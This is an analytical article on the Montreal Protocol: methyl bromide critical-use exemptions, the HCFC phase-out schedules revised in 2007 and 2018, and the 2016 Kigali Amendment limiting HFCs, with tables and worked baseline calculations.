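The parties adopted the test at the same 1997 meeting, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IX/6*. A government must determine that losing methyl bromide for a particular use would cause "a significant market disruption". It must also find that users have no technically and economically feasible alternative that is acceptable for health and the environment and suits their crops and conditions. Even then, the parties should permit new production only if users have taken all feasible steps to reduce use and leaks, existing stocks are insufficient, and the country is working to develop and approve alternatives.

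The government sends its request, called a nomination, to the secretariat. The technology panel's Methyl Bromide Technical Options Committee reviews it, the panel makes a recommendation, and the parties decide. The panel's mandate covers only the alternatives and the conditions on production, not market disruption, so each government judges market disruption in its own case.

The parties also left "economically feasible" undefined. Most alternatives are feasible if growers accept a large enough loss, so applying the term meant deciding how much loss they should have to bear. The exemption for essential uses of other chemicals was narrower, since it covered only uses necessary for health, safety or the functioning of society.

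The committee, whose members were unpaid, received more than 140 nominations for 2005. When it could not verify a claim, it gave the government "the benefit of the doubt", according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–26 March 2004* (2004). In 2003 the panel marked many such nominations "noted". The parties told it to decide on these 47 nominations, which totalled 10,514 tonnes. It then recommended all or part of 44 of them, totalling 8,511 tonnes (UNEP's *Report of the First Extraordinary Meeting of the Parties* (2004)). In many cases, an alternative existed but national or local rules prevented growers from using it.

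### The extraordinary meeting of March 2004

For 2005, the first year of the phase-out, the United States asked for an exemption equal to 39% of its 1991 baseline, more than the 30% the treaty had allowed in 2003 and 2004. The U.S. government's *2003 Nomination for a Critical Use Exemption for Methyl Bromide* (2003) pointed out that the country had kept consumption below the treaty's limits over the previous decade and was still seeking alternatives.

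The United States wanted exemptions that lasted several years, while the European Community wanted annual ones that shrank each time. The parties could not agree at their regular meeting in Nairobi in November 2003, so they called the first extraordinary meeting in the Protocol's history, in Montreal from 24 to 26 March 2004.

European governments could not easily object to exemptions as such, because several had requested their own. A British minister told Parliament that methyl bromide "should not be phased back in by excessive critical uses" (Hansard, 2004), but Britain had also requested exemptions.

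The process could be informal, as an exchange about strawberries showed. A Californian growers' group told the meeting that the panel's recommendation for them was too low and asked for 1,542 tonnes. The committee's co-chair immediately agreed that the panel should revisit the figure. The European Community objected that this was unfair to countries whose growers were absent. The co-chair then said he had repeated the number without meaning to endorse it, and the meeting sent the request back to his committee. Spain also asked for more methyl bromide for strawberries, and the parties granted it before the meeting ended.

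The compromise set separate caps on use and on new supply. Eleven countries could use a total of 13,256 tonnes, for 2005 only. None could produce or import more than 30% of its 1991 baseline for these uses, and anything beyond that had to come from stocks. The United States received a production and consumption allowance of 7,659 tonnes, Italy 2,133 and Spain 1,059, while the other eight countries shared 1,302. For the United States, the planned phase-out therefore became a freeze on new supply at the 2004 limit.

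Existing stocks weakened the American case for an exemption. An environmental group told the meeting that recent data suggested the United States had stocks equal to more than 40% of its baseline. If so, they could have covered its entire request for 2005. But the parties' decision counted only stocks that a government itself "recognized to be available", so the US government could decide how much of its own stock counted.

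The exemptions also affected developing countries' limits. The parties had planned to agree by 2003 on further cuts for these countries between 2005 and 2015. Many developing countries refused until they knew how much methyl bromide richer countries would keep using, because their farmers would be competing with growers who still had it. The parties postponed the question and never adopted the extra cuts. They also invited the Multilateral Fund's executive committee to consider giving more time to countries that had promised a faster phase-out. The missing cuts mattered less because the technology panel expected projects already agreed with the Fund to halve developing countries' use by 2007.

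### How the exemptions shrank

The parties approved further requests in November 2004, which raised the total for 2005 to about 16,050 tonnes. The Ozone Secretariat's *Ozone Timeline* nonetheless gives 2004 as the year developed countries phased out methyl bromide.

The table combines American figures from EPA's *Critical Use Exemption Information* with world totals from the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024), rounded to the nearest ten tonnes.

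| Year | US request, % of 1991 | US grant, % of 1991 | World requests, tonnes | World grants, tonnes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2005 | 39 | 37 | 18,700 | 16,050 |
| 2006 | 35 | 32 | 15,610 | 13,410 |
| 2007 | 29 | 26 | 10,670 | 9,160 |
| 2008 | 23 | 21 | 8,300 | 6,990 |
| 2009 | 19.5 | 16.7 | 6,240 | 5,260 |
| 2010 | 13.4 | 12.7 | 4,040 | 3,570 |
| 2011 | 9.4 | 8.1 | 2,930 | 2,340 |
| 2012 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 1,460 | 1,260 |
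| 2013 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 740 | 610 |

The US grant fell from roughly 9,400 tonnes in 2005 to about 560 in 2013, compared with a baseline of about 25,500 tonnes. By 2016 it covered only Californian strawberries and dry-cured pork, according to EPA's *Methyl Bromide*. World grants rose to 745 tonnes in 2015, when developing countries reached their own deadline and could apply for exemptions, and then fell again. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/8* allowed Canada 2.85 tonnes for strawberry plants in 2025, the only request for that year. In June 2025 Canada's pesticide regulator cancelled the use of methyl bromide on soil before planting, according to Farms.com's *Do you use Methyl bromide and its associated end-use products?* (2025).

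### Whether the exemptions defeated the limit

Gareau (2010), in *A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out*, contrasts the parties' treatment of CFCs with the delay over methyl bromide, and argues that the exemptions put growers' profits before precaution. The wording of the test partly supports this. Market disruption and economic feasibility both concern losses to people who use or buy the chemical, and the test does not require comparing those losses with the harm to the ozone layer.

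Economists would normally make that comparison. In *Economics of the "Critical Use" of Methyl Bromide Under the Montreal Protocol*, DeCanio and Norman (2005) propose weighing users' costs against what people are willing to pay to reduce the damage, so a grower's loss alone would not justify an exemption. Suppose that giving up a kilogram of methyl bromide costs a grower $20 and people would pay $30 to avoid the ozone loss it causes. An exemption would then leave society $10 worse off for each kilogram, even if the grower could not afford the alternative.

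Several governments argued in 2004 that too little flexibility could break the consensus on a phase-out altogether. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported rumours that the United States might leave the treaty over the issue, but said that the high-level involvement of governments and renewed commitments to the treaty had rebutted them. The evidence for the threat is therefore weak. If exemptions did keep the United States in the treaty, they probably did more good than harm, because the treaty also governed American use of every other listed chemical.

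There is better evidence that the exemptions were temporary, although it is harder to say how much annual review contributed. The American request fell by 94% between 2005 and 2013. The parties granted 86% to 95% of it each year, so their direct cuts explain little of the decline in exemptions. EPA's *2010 Critical Use Exemption Nominations from the Phaseout of Methyl Bromide* attributes the smaller requests to new alternatives, among other factors.

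Review probably helped indirectly. The 2004 meeting required governments that wanted later exemptions to submit plans for ending them, and those plans were meant to avoid increasing use. The United States also appears to have lowered one request during review. It first asked for 15.7% of its baseline for 2010, but EPA's later figure is 13.4%. A three-year exemption at the 2005 level would have allowed a total of 111% of one year's baseline use by the end of 2007, whereas the annual grants totaled 95%.

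The total effect can be measured against the 1995 schedule. A country that used 100 units in 1991 could have consumed 750 units from 1999 to 2009 under the 1995 schedule, compared with 310 under the 1997 one, a saving of 440. On the same scale, the American exemptions from 2005 to 2013 add up to about 160 units, or a little over a third of the saving. The share is somewhat smaller for new production, since some of the supply came from stocks. The comparison also assumes that the parties would have granted no exemptions after a 2010 phase-out, which favors the 1995 schedule.

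The tonnages support the critics' complaint about 2005 and 2006, when the United States had permission to use more methyl bromide than the 2004 limit. Over the whole period, the tonnages fit the defenders' account better. The exemptions delayed the end of American use by more than a decade, but the earlier deadline still produced much larger cuts than the schedule it replaced.

### Quarantine and pre-shipment

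The treaty has never limited methyl bromide for quarantine and pre-shipment treatment. Quarantine treatment kills pests that a country wants to keep out, for example in imported timber. Pre-shipment treatment is done shortly before export to meet the official requirements of the importing or exporting country. Methyl bromide used for these treatments does not count towards a country's production or consumption limit, so no government has to apply for an exemption or show that it lacks an alternative. In 1999 the parties added a duty to report the amounts used.

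Experts estimated this use at around 11,000 tonnes in 2002 and 18,000 in 2004, and thought both figures were too low because not all countries supplied full data (Scoop's *Parties Move To Protect World's Vital Ozone Layer*). The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Progress of work and emerging issues* (2025) gives a figure of about 10,000 tonnes, after a rise of roughly 25% in 2024. Critical-use exemptions came to less than four tonnes that year.

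Quarantine and pre-shipment use also adds up to much more over time. Critical-use grants from 2005 to 2025 total about 61,000 tonnes, less than the world made for farming in 1991 alone. If quarantine and pre-shipment use averaged 10,000 tonnes a year over the same period, it came to more than 200,000 tonnes.

The panel reported in November 2025 that countries had apparently ended all other consumption, which was once 62,000 tonnes, and that methyl bromide emissions were no longer falling. Alternatives exist for the remaining uses, including most pre-shipment treatment, which makes up about 35% of the total. Some countries also classify fumigating soil before planting as quarantine treatment, which keeps it outside the limits. The panel planned to examine whether this classification was technically justified.

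## HCFCs: limits on a replacement, brought forward in 2007

Hydrochlorofluorocarbons, or HCFCs, resemble CFCs but also contain hydrogen. The hydrogen makes them break down more easily in the lower atmosphere, so only a small part of emissions reaches the stratosphere. HCFC-22, the most common one, has an ODP of 0.055, about a twentieth of CFC-12's. HCFCs also work well as refrigerants and foam-blowing agents, which made them an obvious replacement while the parties were bringing the CFC deadlines forward.

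Velders, Andersen and colleagues (2007), in *The importance of the Montreal Protocol in protecting climate*, estimate that the world ended about 80% of its use of ozone-depleting chemicals without turning to HCFCs or other fluorocarbons. Firms used unrelated chemicals, changed their manufacturing processes or did without. Refrigeration and air conditioning relied much more heavily on HCFCs.

The parties accepted HCFCs only as "transitional substances", according to *HCFC Phase Out* (2007) by the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group. EIA's main complaint was that some HCFCs warm the climate up to 2,000 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. HCFCs also contain chlorine, so enough growth in their use could offset the benefit of their low ODP.

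### The caps of 1992, 1995 and 1999

The parties adopted the first HCFC limits in Copenhagen in 1992. A baseline of past HCFC use alone would have left no room for HCFCs to replace CFCs, so they added a small share of each developed country's past CFC use. From 1996, its HCFC consumption in ODP-tonnes could not exceed

HCFC consumption in 1989 + 3.1% of CFC consumption in 1989.

In Vienna in 1995, the parties lowered the share of 1989 CFC consumption included in the HCFC cap from 3.1% to 2.8%, which is still the figure in the treaty. For a country that consumed 200 ODP-tonnes of HCFCs and 10,000 of CFCs in 1989, the cap fell from 510 to 480 ODP-tonnes.

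The CFC part of that cap, 280 ODP-tonnes, allows about 5,100 tonnes of HCFC-22. The country could therefore replace about half of its CFCs with HCFC-22, tonne for tonne, and had to find something else for the rest. With HCFC-141b, a foam-blowing agent with twice the ODP, it could replace only a quarter.

The cap was due to fall to 65% of its initial level in 2004, 35% in 2010, 10% in 2015 and 0.5% in 2020, and to reach zero in 2030. The parties also promised to "endeavour" to use HCFCs only where more environmentally suitable alternatives were not available. That promise has no numerical limit, so it is hard to tell when a country has broken it.

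These limits covered consumption only, so a developed country could make as many HCFCs as it liked for export. The Beijing Amendment of 1999 closed most of that gap by freezing developed countries' production from 2004. The production limit is the average of the consumption cap above and a production figure, which applies the same formula to what the country produced in 1989. If the country in the example produced 300 ODP-tonnes of HCFCs and 12,000 of CFCs that year, its production figure is 300 + 336 = 636, and its limit is (480 + 636) / 2 = 558. It could exceed this by 15% to supply developing countries. The amendment also banned trade in HCFCs with countries that had not accepted the limits on them, starting in 2004.

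Developing countries had much looser terms. They could use HCFCs without limit until 2015, had to freeze their use at the 2015 level from 2016, and had to stop in 2040.

### A baseline that rewarded growth

Under those terms, a developing country that used more HCFCs in 2015 would have a higher limit for the next 24 years. The rule gave governments little reason to slow the growth in HCFC use that followed, but it didn't cause it. The main cause was economic growth. Another was a subsidy under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, which paid makers of HCFC-22 to destroy a by-product, HFC-23. They could earn more from this subsidy than from the HCFC-22 itself.

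In 1998, the treaty's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) projected that developing countries would use 163,000 tonnes of HCFCs in 2015. *Landmark Agreement To Strengthen Montreal Protocol Provides Powerful Climate Mitigation*, by Kaniaru, Shende and Zaelke, reports that the panel's later estimates exceeded 700,000 tonnes. Zaelke headed an advocacy group that had campaigned for faster cuts, and Shende worked for the UN Environment Programme, so the article presents the supporters' case.

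In 2006 the science panel also pushed back its expected dates for the ozone layer's recovery by fifteen years over Antarctica, to 2065, and by five years over the middle latitudes, to 2049. Higher forecasts of HCFC production explained part of the middle-latitude delay. The parties noted the later dates "with concern" in a decision.

TEAP's *Report of the Task Force on HCFC Issues* (2007) calculated that, if the limits stayed as they were, world emissions of all ozone-depleting substances would keep falling until about 2025. Emissions would then level off at just over 50,000 ODP-tonnes a year until developing countries reached their 2040 deadline.

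### The old and new schedules

In March 2007 nine governments, including the United States and the island states of Mauritius and Micronesia, submitted six proposals for faster cuts. Argentina and Brazil submitted one of them jointly. The parties adopted an adjustment by consensus that September in Montreal, at the treaty's twentieth-anniversary meeting. The table gives the limits on consumption, based on the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex III* (2007) and on a comparison by EFCTC, a European industry body.

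| From | Developed, old | Developed, new | Developing, old | Developing, new |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2010 | 35% | 25% | no limit | no limit |
| 2013 | 35% | 25% | no limit | 100% |
| 2015 | 10% | 10% | no limit | 90% |
| 2016 | 10% | 10% | 100% | 90% |
| 2020 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 100% | 65% |
| 2025 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 100% | 32.5% |
| 2030 | zero | zero | 100% | 2.5% on average |
| 2040 | zero | zero | zero | zero |

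Developed countries' percentages are relative to the cap in the formula above. Developing countries' old percentages are relative to their use in 2015. Their new percentages are relative to their average use in 2009 and 2010.

For developed countries, the consumption limits hardly changed. The cut required from 2010 grew by ten percentage points, which lowered total allowed consumption over five years by half of one year's baseline. The production limits changed more. The old text had only frozen production, which now had to fall by the same percentages as consumption, although producers could exceed the limit by 10% of their baseline until 2020 to supply developing countries. The European Union had already decided to ban the sale and use of newly made HCFCs from 2010, so the new limits required little of it.

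Developing countries took on most of the new cuts. Their phase-out moved from 2040 to 2030, apart from a small allowance for servicing old equipment. If a developing country used 100 units a year in 2009 and 2010, and its use would otherwise have stayed at that level, the old schedule would have allowed it 2,700 units from 2013 to 2039. The new schedule allows 200 during the 2013–2014 freeze, 450 in 2015–2019, 325 in 2020–2024, 162.5 in 2025–2029 and 25 for servicing in 2030–2039. The total is about 1,160 units, a cut of 57%. The real cut was larger because use was growing.

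The parties argued longest over the baseline and the size of the steps, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Montreal Protocol MOP 19* (2007). The United States proposed a baseline of 2008 and 2009, while many developing countries wanted 2009 and 2010 or later. In a second briefing, EIA (2007) assumed that developing countries' use would grow by 10.9% a year until 2015. At that rate, a baseline one year later raises every limit above zero by 10.9%. On the last evening, developing countries got the later baseline and accepted larger cuts in return.

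The agreed baseline was still two to three years away, so countries could raise their limits by using more HCFCs in the meantime. The old baseline had been eight years away, which would have given them longer to do this.

### The climate argument

Kaniaru and colleagues credit the paper by Velders and colleagues with much of the momentum behind the proposals. The paper appeared in the same month and compared actual emissions of ozone-depleting substances with those in a hypothetical world without the Montreal Protocol, where emissions grew by 2 to 3% a year from 1987. The researchers converted emissions of each gas into the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming over a century.

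By 2010, they estimated, the treaty would prevent emissions equivalent to 13.3–16.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. They subtracted about 3 billion because ozone is a greenhouse gas, so destroying it cools the climate slightly, and another 0.9 billion for hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which had replaced some of the chemicals and also warm the climate. That left 9.7–12.5 billion tonnes. By their calculation, meeting the Kyoto Protocol's first target would save about 2 billion tonnes a year, so the ozone treaty's net benefit to the climate was five or six times as large.

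The paper did not estimate the benefit of phasing out HCFCs faster. According to the paper, the usual replacements for HCFC-22 were blends of HFCs with an even stronger warming effect, which could cancel at least part of that benefit. The paper was influential because it showed that the Montreal Protocol was already an effective climate treaty.

In *Climate Benefits of the Montreal Protocol*, Fahey and Daniel (2008) told a scientific review that the earlier paper they had co-written had "facilitated" the agreement. They were judging their own work, but they could point out that several of the proposals cited it. Nearly all the proposals mentioned climate benefits. The United States, which had stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol, told the meeting that faster HCFC cuts would do more for the climate than Kyoto's existing measures.

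The climate argument better explains why some governments proposed the change than why the others accepted it. Kuwait called a faster phase-out unrealistic given rising demand in Asia and a lack of alternatives. China, the largest producer and user of HCFCs, raised similar objections and warned of economic harm. Japan said controlling leaks would bring as much benefit. The European Community, India and Indonesia thought the UN climate convention was the right place to deal with the warming effects. None of the objectors disputed that HCFCs warm the climate, so better evidence of this would not have persuaded them.

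### Alternatives and money

The evidence on alternatives was good but incomplete. TEAP concluded that the technology for a wider phase-out existed, because several industries and regions had already completed one. Kaniaru and colleagues write that substitutes were on sale for almost every use. TEAP was more cautious about refrigeration, the largest source of emissions. Cooling equipment needs refilling for many years after its sale, and TEAP was unsure when suitable replacements with a low warming effect would be ready. It also knew of several specialist uses with no workable alternative. TEAP did not estimate costs, so developing countries were accepting a schedule without an official figure for its cost to them.

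This made the promise of funding more important. Many donors thought the ozone problem was nearly solved and expected the Multilateral Fund to wind down. Japan opposed increasing the fund's budget. Argentina and Brazil wanted a legal link between the funding and the new limits.

Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XIX/6*, the parties agreed that funding would be "stable and sufficient" to meet all the agreed extra costs of the faster schedule. They also told the Fund's executive committee to change two of its rules. One had excluded factories built after 1995, presumably including many of those behind the recent growth. The other had normally kept the Fund from paying to convert the same factory twice. A refrigerator factory that had taken the Fund's money to switch from CFCs to HCFCs would now need a "second conversion". Without the second change, the countries that had acted early on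 CFCs would have had to pay for the next step themselves.

The promise doesn't specify an amount, and it is in a decision rather than in the treaty. But the treaty already provided part of the link that Argentina and Brazil wanted. A 1990 clause suspends non-compliance proceedings when a developing country reports inadequate funding, and that clause also covers the HCFC limits.

### The estimated gains

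TEAP had modelled two faster phase-outs, each starting from a freeze at the 2015 level. A steady decline from 2021 to 2030 would avoid about 350,000 ODP-tonnes of emissions from refrigeration by 2050, and a decline from 2016 to 2025 would avoid about 470,000. If use grew faster before 2015, they would avoid about 500,000 and 670,000. The parties adopted a schedule between the two, which begins cutting before the slower one and finishes after the faster one.

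The official science assessment of 2010 examined the adopted schedule. NOAA's *Scientific Summary Chapter 5* estimates that it would save 0.6–0.8 million ODP-tonnes between 2011 and 2050 and return the ozone-depleting chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere to their 1980 level four to five years sooner. TEAP's highest estimate for HCFC cuts alone had been 3.3 years.

The climate benefit is less certain. Fahey and Daniel put it at the equivalent of 12–15 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, and Kaniaru and colleagues at 16 billion or more by 2040. By comparison, meeting Kyoto's first target for all five years of its first period would save about 10 billion. Both estimates of the HCFC benefit depend on what replaces the HCFCs. If an air conditioner leaks the same weight of an HFC with the same warming effect as the HCFC it replaced, the climate gains nothing, although the ozone layer still benefits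 fully. In the 2007 decision, the parties told the Fund to give priority to climate-friendly substitutes but did not limit HFCs.

Developing countries froze their HCFC use in 2013 and made the first 10% cut in 2015, according to the Ozone Secretariat. Rooper (2024), in *An International Climate Success Story*, reported that atmospheric HCFCs had fallen for the first time on record, by about three-quarters of a percent. Developed countries' older limits also contributed to this fall.

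### The uses that remain after the phase-out

The 2007 schedules reach zero in 2020 for developed countries and 2030 for developing ones, but each has an allowance for the following ten years. Developed countries may use 0.5% of their baseline each year until 2030. Developing countries may use an average of 2.5% a year until 2040, so a country could use 5% a year for five years and then nothing. In the 2007 text, both allowances covered only servicing refrigerators and air conditioners already in use on the phase-out date.

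In Quito in November 2018, the parties widened the list for developed countries. The Centre for International Law's text adds the servicing of existing fire-protection equipment, solvents for making rocket engines, and medical sprays for treating burns. The 0.5% cap and the 2030 end date stayed the same. The adjustment took effect in June 2019, six months before the phase-out.

Over ten years, the allowance adds up to 5% of one year's baseline. The American baseline is about 15,200 ODP-tonnes, so the United States may use about 76 ODP-tonnes a year, or 1,400 tonnes of HCFC-22. Israel's limit, which it exceeded in 2024, is 1.6 ODP-tonnes, or about 29 tonnes of HCFC-22. Countries could already have used the whole allowance for servicing, so the longer list of permitted uses did not raise the maximum. It may still raise actual use, because demand for rocket solvents and burn sprays will not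 necessarily fall as old equipment wears out, as demand for servicing does.

The Quito adjustment also added an uncapped exception for any further HCFC use that the parties agree is essential, so they can together choose to go beyond 0.5%. They added a similar exception for developing countries after 2030.

The 2.5% allowance for developing countries came up for review in 2025. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that delegates at a working-group meeting in Bangkok that July agreed to keep it and concluded that this needed no formal decision. Over the decade, the allowance totals 25% of one year's baseline. EIA's projection implies that developing countries used roughly 440,000 tonnes a year in 2009 and 2010, which would make the allowance about 11,000 tonnes a year, or 110,000 over the decade. If all of that were HCFC-22, it would equal about 6,000 ODP-tonnes, around 1% of the saving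 projected in the 2010 assessment for the 2007 adjustment.

Both outcomes look much more like planned flexibility than erosion. The parties wrote the allowances into the 2007 deal and set dates for reviewing them, 2015 for developed countries and 2025 for developing ones. After TEAP warned that some specialist uses had no alternative, the parties also agreed in 2007 to consider essential uses later. The Quito decision came three years late and loosened the limit by permitting uses that the 2007 text would have banned. But the amounts are tiny compared with the methyl bromide exemptions, which allowed the United States 37% of its baseline in 2005. The 2025 review did not loosen the limits, though the parties passed up a small chance to tighten them.

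Another part of the Quito agreement could matter more. In the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXX/2*, the parties agreed to examine "the flexibility of the HCFC schedule adjustment" in line with the 2016 amendment, which limits HFCs. The reasoning is that a country with no proven alternative to HCFCs may have to switch to HFCs and then switch again when the HFC limits tighten. A later HCFC deadline would spare it one switch, but postponing the 2025 cut by a single year would have let a developing country use an extra 32.5% of its baseline, more than the entire servicing allowance for 2030–2039. The parties have not adopted such a delay.

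## HFCs and the Kigali Amendment of 2016

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) replaced many of the CFCs and HCFCs that the parties were phasing out. HFCs contain no chlorine or bromine, so they do not destroy ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. The treaty now assigns each HFC a global warming potential (GWP), the warming a tonne causes over a century relative to a tonne of carbon dioxide. HFC-134a, for many years the standard refrigerant in car air conditioners, has a GWP of 1,430.

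In 2016 world HFC consumption was growing by 10–15% a year, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), because firms needed substitutes for the older chemicals and more people were buying refrigerators and air conditioners. HFCs account for only about 2% of greenhouse gas emissions, but the Secretariat expected HFC emissions to almost triple without new limits, from the equivalent of 1.45 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2020 to 4.26 billion in 2050. In October 2016, at a meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, the parties agreed to limit HFCs, the first chemicals they had listed that do not deplete the ozone layer.

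### The case for using an ozone treaty

The Secretariat justifies adding HFCs by citing an obligation in the Vienna Convention, the Protocol's parent treaty. The Convention requires its parties to protect health and the environment against adverse effects, which it defines to include changes in climate.

The argument is weak in one respect: the Convention is concerned with activities that modify the ozone layer, and HFCs barely affect it. Supporters answered that the parties were responsible for the consequences of banning the alternatives, which had created much of the demand for HFCs. An opponent could reply that a treaty doesn't necessarily have authority over all its side effects. No court had to settle the question, because an amendment binds only the governments that ratify it, and a government that ratifies has little basis for objecting that the subject was outside the treaty.

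The practical case for controlling HFCs under the Montreal Protocol was stronger. The UN climate convention deals with emissions, and HFCs leak slowly from an enormous number of machines. The Montreal Protocol instead limits production and consumption, which governments can check at a fairly small number of chemical plants and at customs. Substitutes already existed for many uses. The Protocol also had a fund, expert panels and a compliance procedure that the parties had been using for decades.

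### Seven years of objections

In 2008, the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, was among the first to propose an HFC amendment, according to *10 Years After Kigali*, by its staff members Kaur, Doniger and colleagues (2026). Micronesia and Mauritius made a formal proposal in 2009, and the United States, Canada and Mexico followed with a joint one. India, China, Brazil and the Gulf states blocked formal negotiations on both proposals for several years.

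China changed its position first, when President Xi Jinping agreed with President Obama in June 2013 to work towards a phase-down of HFCs. India submitted its own proposal in 2015, with much later dates than the others. In November 2015, the parties met in Dubai and agreed to work towards an amendment in 2016, starting by finding solutions to a list of objections.

India and the Gulf states had argued that HFCs belonged under the climate convention, partly on grounds of fairness, because that convention placed its main duties on rich countries. To address this objection, the amendment includes a clause, printed in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (2024), stating that it is not intended to remove HFCs from the commitments in the climate convention or its Kyoto Protocol. Countries could therefore limit HFC production under the Montreal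 Protocol and keep their duties on HFC emissions under the climate convention.

Few Indian households had an air conditioner in 2016, and India's main concern was that a limit close to current use would hold the country to a low level just as demand was starting to grow quickly. India first proposed a baseline of 2028–2030 and a freeze in 2031, while most developing countries accepted a baseline of 2020–2022 and a freeze in 2024. The compromise put ten developing countries (India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and the six Gulf monarchies) in a second group, with a baseline of 2024–2026 and a freeze in 2028.

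The Gulf states also had a technical objection. Air conditioners lose efficiency as the air outside gets hotter, and some likely substitutes were flammable or had little record of use in extreme heat. The parties responded with an exemption for hot countries. A country qualifies if its peak monthly average temperature is above 35°C for at least two months a year, on average, over ten consecutive years. The parties listed 34 countries, including all six Gulf monarchies but not India. The exemption covers certain types of air conditioner for which no suitable alternative exists, and a country must notify the secretariat before using it. The Multilateral Fund does not pay to replace HFCs while they are exempt, which gives a country some reason not to claim more than it needs.

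The parties also asked TEAP to review alternatives in 2022 and every five years after that. A separate review before the 2028 freeze would consider whether the later group needed a two-year delay. The 1990 London agreement had also scheduled a review, but that one was meant to speed up the CFC cuts.

Developing countries also wanted assurance about money. The amendment requires the Fund to pay the agreed extra costs of meeting the HFC limits too. In an accompanying decision, the parties made factories that had already converted once or twice under the treaty eligible for funding, along with production capacity installed as late as 2020, or 2024 for the later group. Delegates negotiated all night and finished at 7.45 a.m. on 15 October.

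### The four schedules

Developed countries also split into two groups. Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan got a slightly easier start than the rest. The table gives the limits on consumption, and the same percentages apply to production.

| | Most developed countries | Five developed countries | Most developing countries | Ten developing countries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
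| Years of HFC use in the baseline | 2011–2013 | 2011–2013 | 2020–2022 | 2024–2026 |
| Share of HCFC baseline added | 15% | 25% | 65% | 65% |
| First limit | 90% from 2019 | 95% from 2020 | 100% from 2024 | 100% from 2028 |
| Second limit | 60% from 2024 | 65% from 2025 | 90% from 2029 | 90% from 2032 |
| Third limit | 30% from 2029 | 30% from 2029 | 70% from 2035 | 80% from 2037 |
| Fourth limit | 20% from 2034 | 20% from 2034 | 50% from 2040 | 70% from 2042 |
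| Final limit | 15% from 2036 | 15% from 2036 | 20% from 2045 | 15% from 2047 |

The amendment phases down HFCs, but every schedule lets countries keep using 15 or 20% of their baseline indefinitely. The parties can also exempt particular uses. For CFCs, the parties moved from a 50% cut to a complete phase-out within three years of signing the Montreal Protocol. They could do the same for HFCs through an adjustment.

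The ten countries on the later schedule end at a lower percentage of their baseline than other developing countries, but this only slightly reduces how much they may consume. Between 2028 and 2046, each may consume a total of 16 times its annual baseline, compared with 12.8 times for a country on the main schedule. From 2047 the later group's annual limit is 5 percentage points lower, so it would take 64 years to offset the extra consumption. This calculation ignores differences in how large the baselines are. If HFC use kept growing at the 2016 rate of 10–15% a year, measuring it four years later would make the HFC part of the baseline 46–75% larger.

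### A baseline worked through

The limits are in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, so a country multiplies its tonnage of each gas by that gas's GWP. It then adds a share of its past HCFC use, because HFCs were going to replace some of those HCFCs. The 1992 formula for HCFCs had likewise added a share of past CFC use, to allow for HCFCs replacing CFCs.

Take a developing country on the main schedule. It used an average of 10,000 tonnes a year of HFC-134a in 2020–2022, and an average of 10,000 tonnes a year of HCFC-22 in 2009 and 2010. HCFC-22 has a GWP of 1,810. The country's baseline is

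10,000 × 1,430 + 65% × 10,000 × 1,810 = 14.3 million + 11.8 million = 26.1 million tonnes.

A "freeze" at 100% of this baseline lets the country consume 82% more HFCs than it did in 2020–2022. The final limit, 20% of the baseline, is 5.2 million tonnes, or 36% of its use in those years.

Whether the 11.8 million tonnes of extra room is enough to replace the HCFCs depends on which substances the country chooses. R-410A, a common refrigerant for air conditioners, is half HFC-32 and half HFC-125 and has a GWP of about 2,088. The country could use about 5,600 tonnes of it, a little over half the weight of the HCFC-22. HFC-32 alone has a GWP of 675, so the country could use 17,400 tonnes. It could also switch to propane or another substance outside the treaty, which would not count toward the limit. As with the ODP-weighted limits of 1987, the treaty sets a total and lets each government choose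 the mixture.

Developed countries add only 15 or 25% of their HCFC baseline, since they had already replaced most of their HCFCs by 2011. That baseline includes 2.8% of the CFCs they used in 1989, before the treaty had taken full effect, so a small part of their HFC allowance today depends on those CFCs. The amendment therefore also had to set GWPs for CFCs. The parties can adjust all of these GWPs later, just as they can adjust the ODPs.

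### Expected effect and results so far

The Secretariat expects the agreed schedules to prevent emissions equivalent to more than 80 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2050. That would avoid 0.1°C of warming by mid-century and up to 0.5°C by 2100. IISD, the institute that publishes the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, gives a range of 0.3–0.5°C for 2100. These figures compare the amendment with a world in which HFC use kept growing. They overstate the amendment's contribution if some countries would have cut HFCs anyway, as the European Union had begun to do by 2016.

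Officials sometimes put the avoided warming at about 1°C, which includes the benefit of more efficient cooling equipment. The Ozone Secretariat notes that most of the cooling sector's emissions come from electricity use. The amendment does not limit electricity use. Manufacturers often redesign equipment when they change the refrigerant and can make it more efficient at the same time, but a country can meet every HFC limit without making its air conditioners more efficient.

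The amendment entered into force on 1 January 2019. In October 2026 the Secretariat counted 175 ratifications, covering over 92% of the world's people, and by mid-November there were 176, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). Seven countries had joined in a year. The 22 still outside include Iran, Iraq and Qatar, three of the ten countries for which the parties created the later schedule. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *48th Meeting of the Open-ended Working Group* (2026) reported that many participants at the July 2026 talks privately doubted that every country would join. Pressure to join will grow in 2033, when the parties must stop trading HFCs with countries that have not accepted the limits.

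World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, according to the Secretariat. The timing fits the schedules, since most developed countries' limit dropped from 90% to 60% in 2024 and most developing countries' freeze began that year. But in developing countries the fall began in 2023, before any limit applied to them and just after their baseline years ended. Some of them may have built up stocks in 2020–2022 to raise their baselines, since imports count as consumption even if they stay in a warehouse. If so, actual use may have peaked later than reported consumption.

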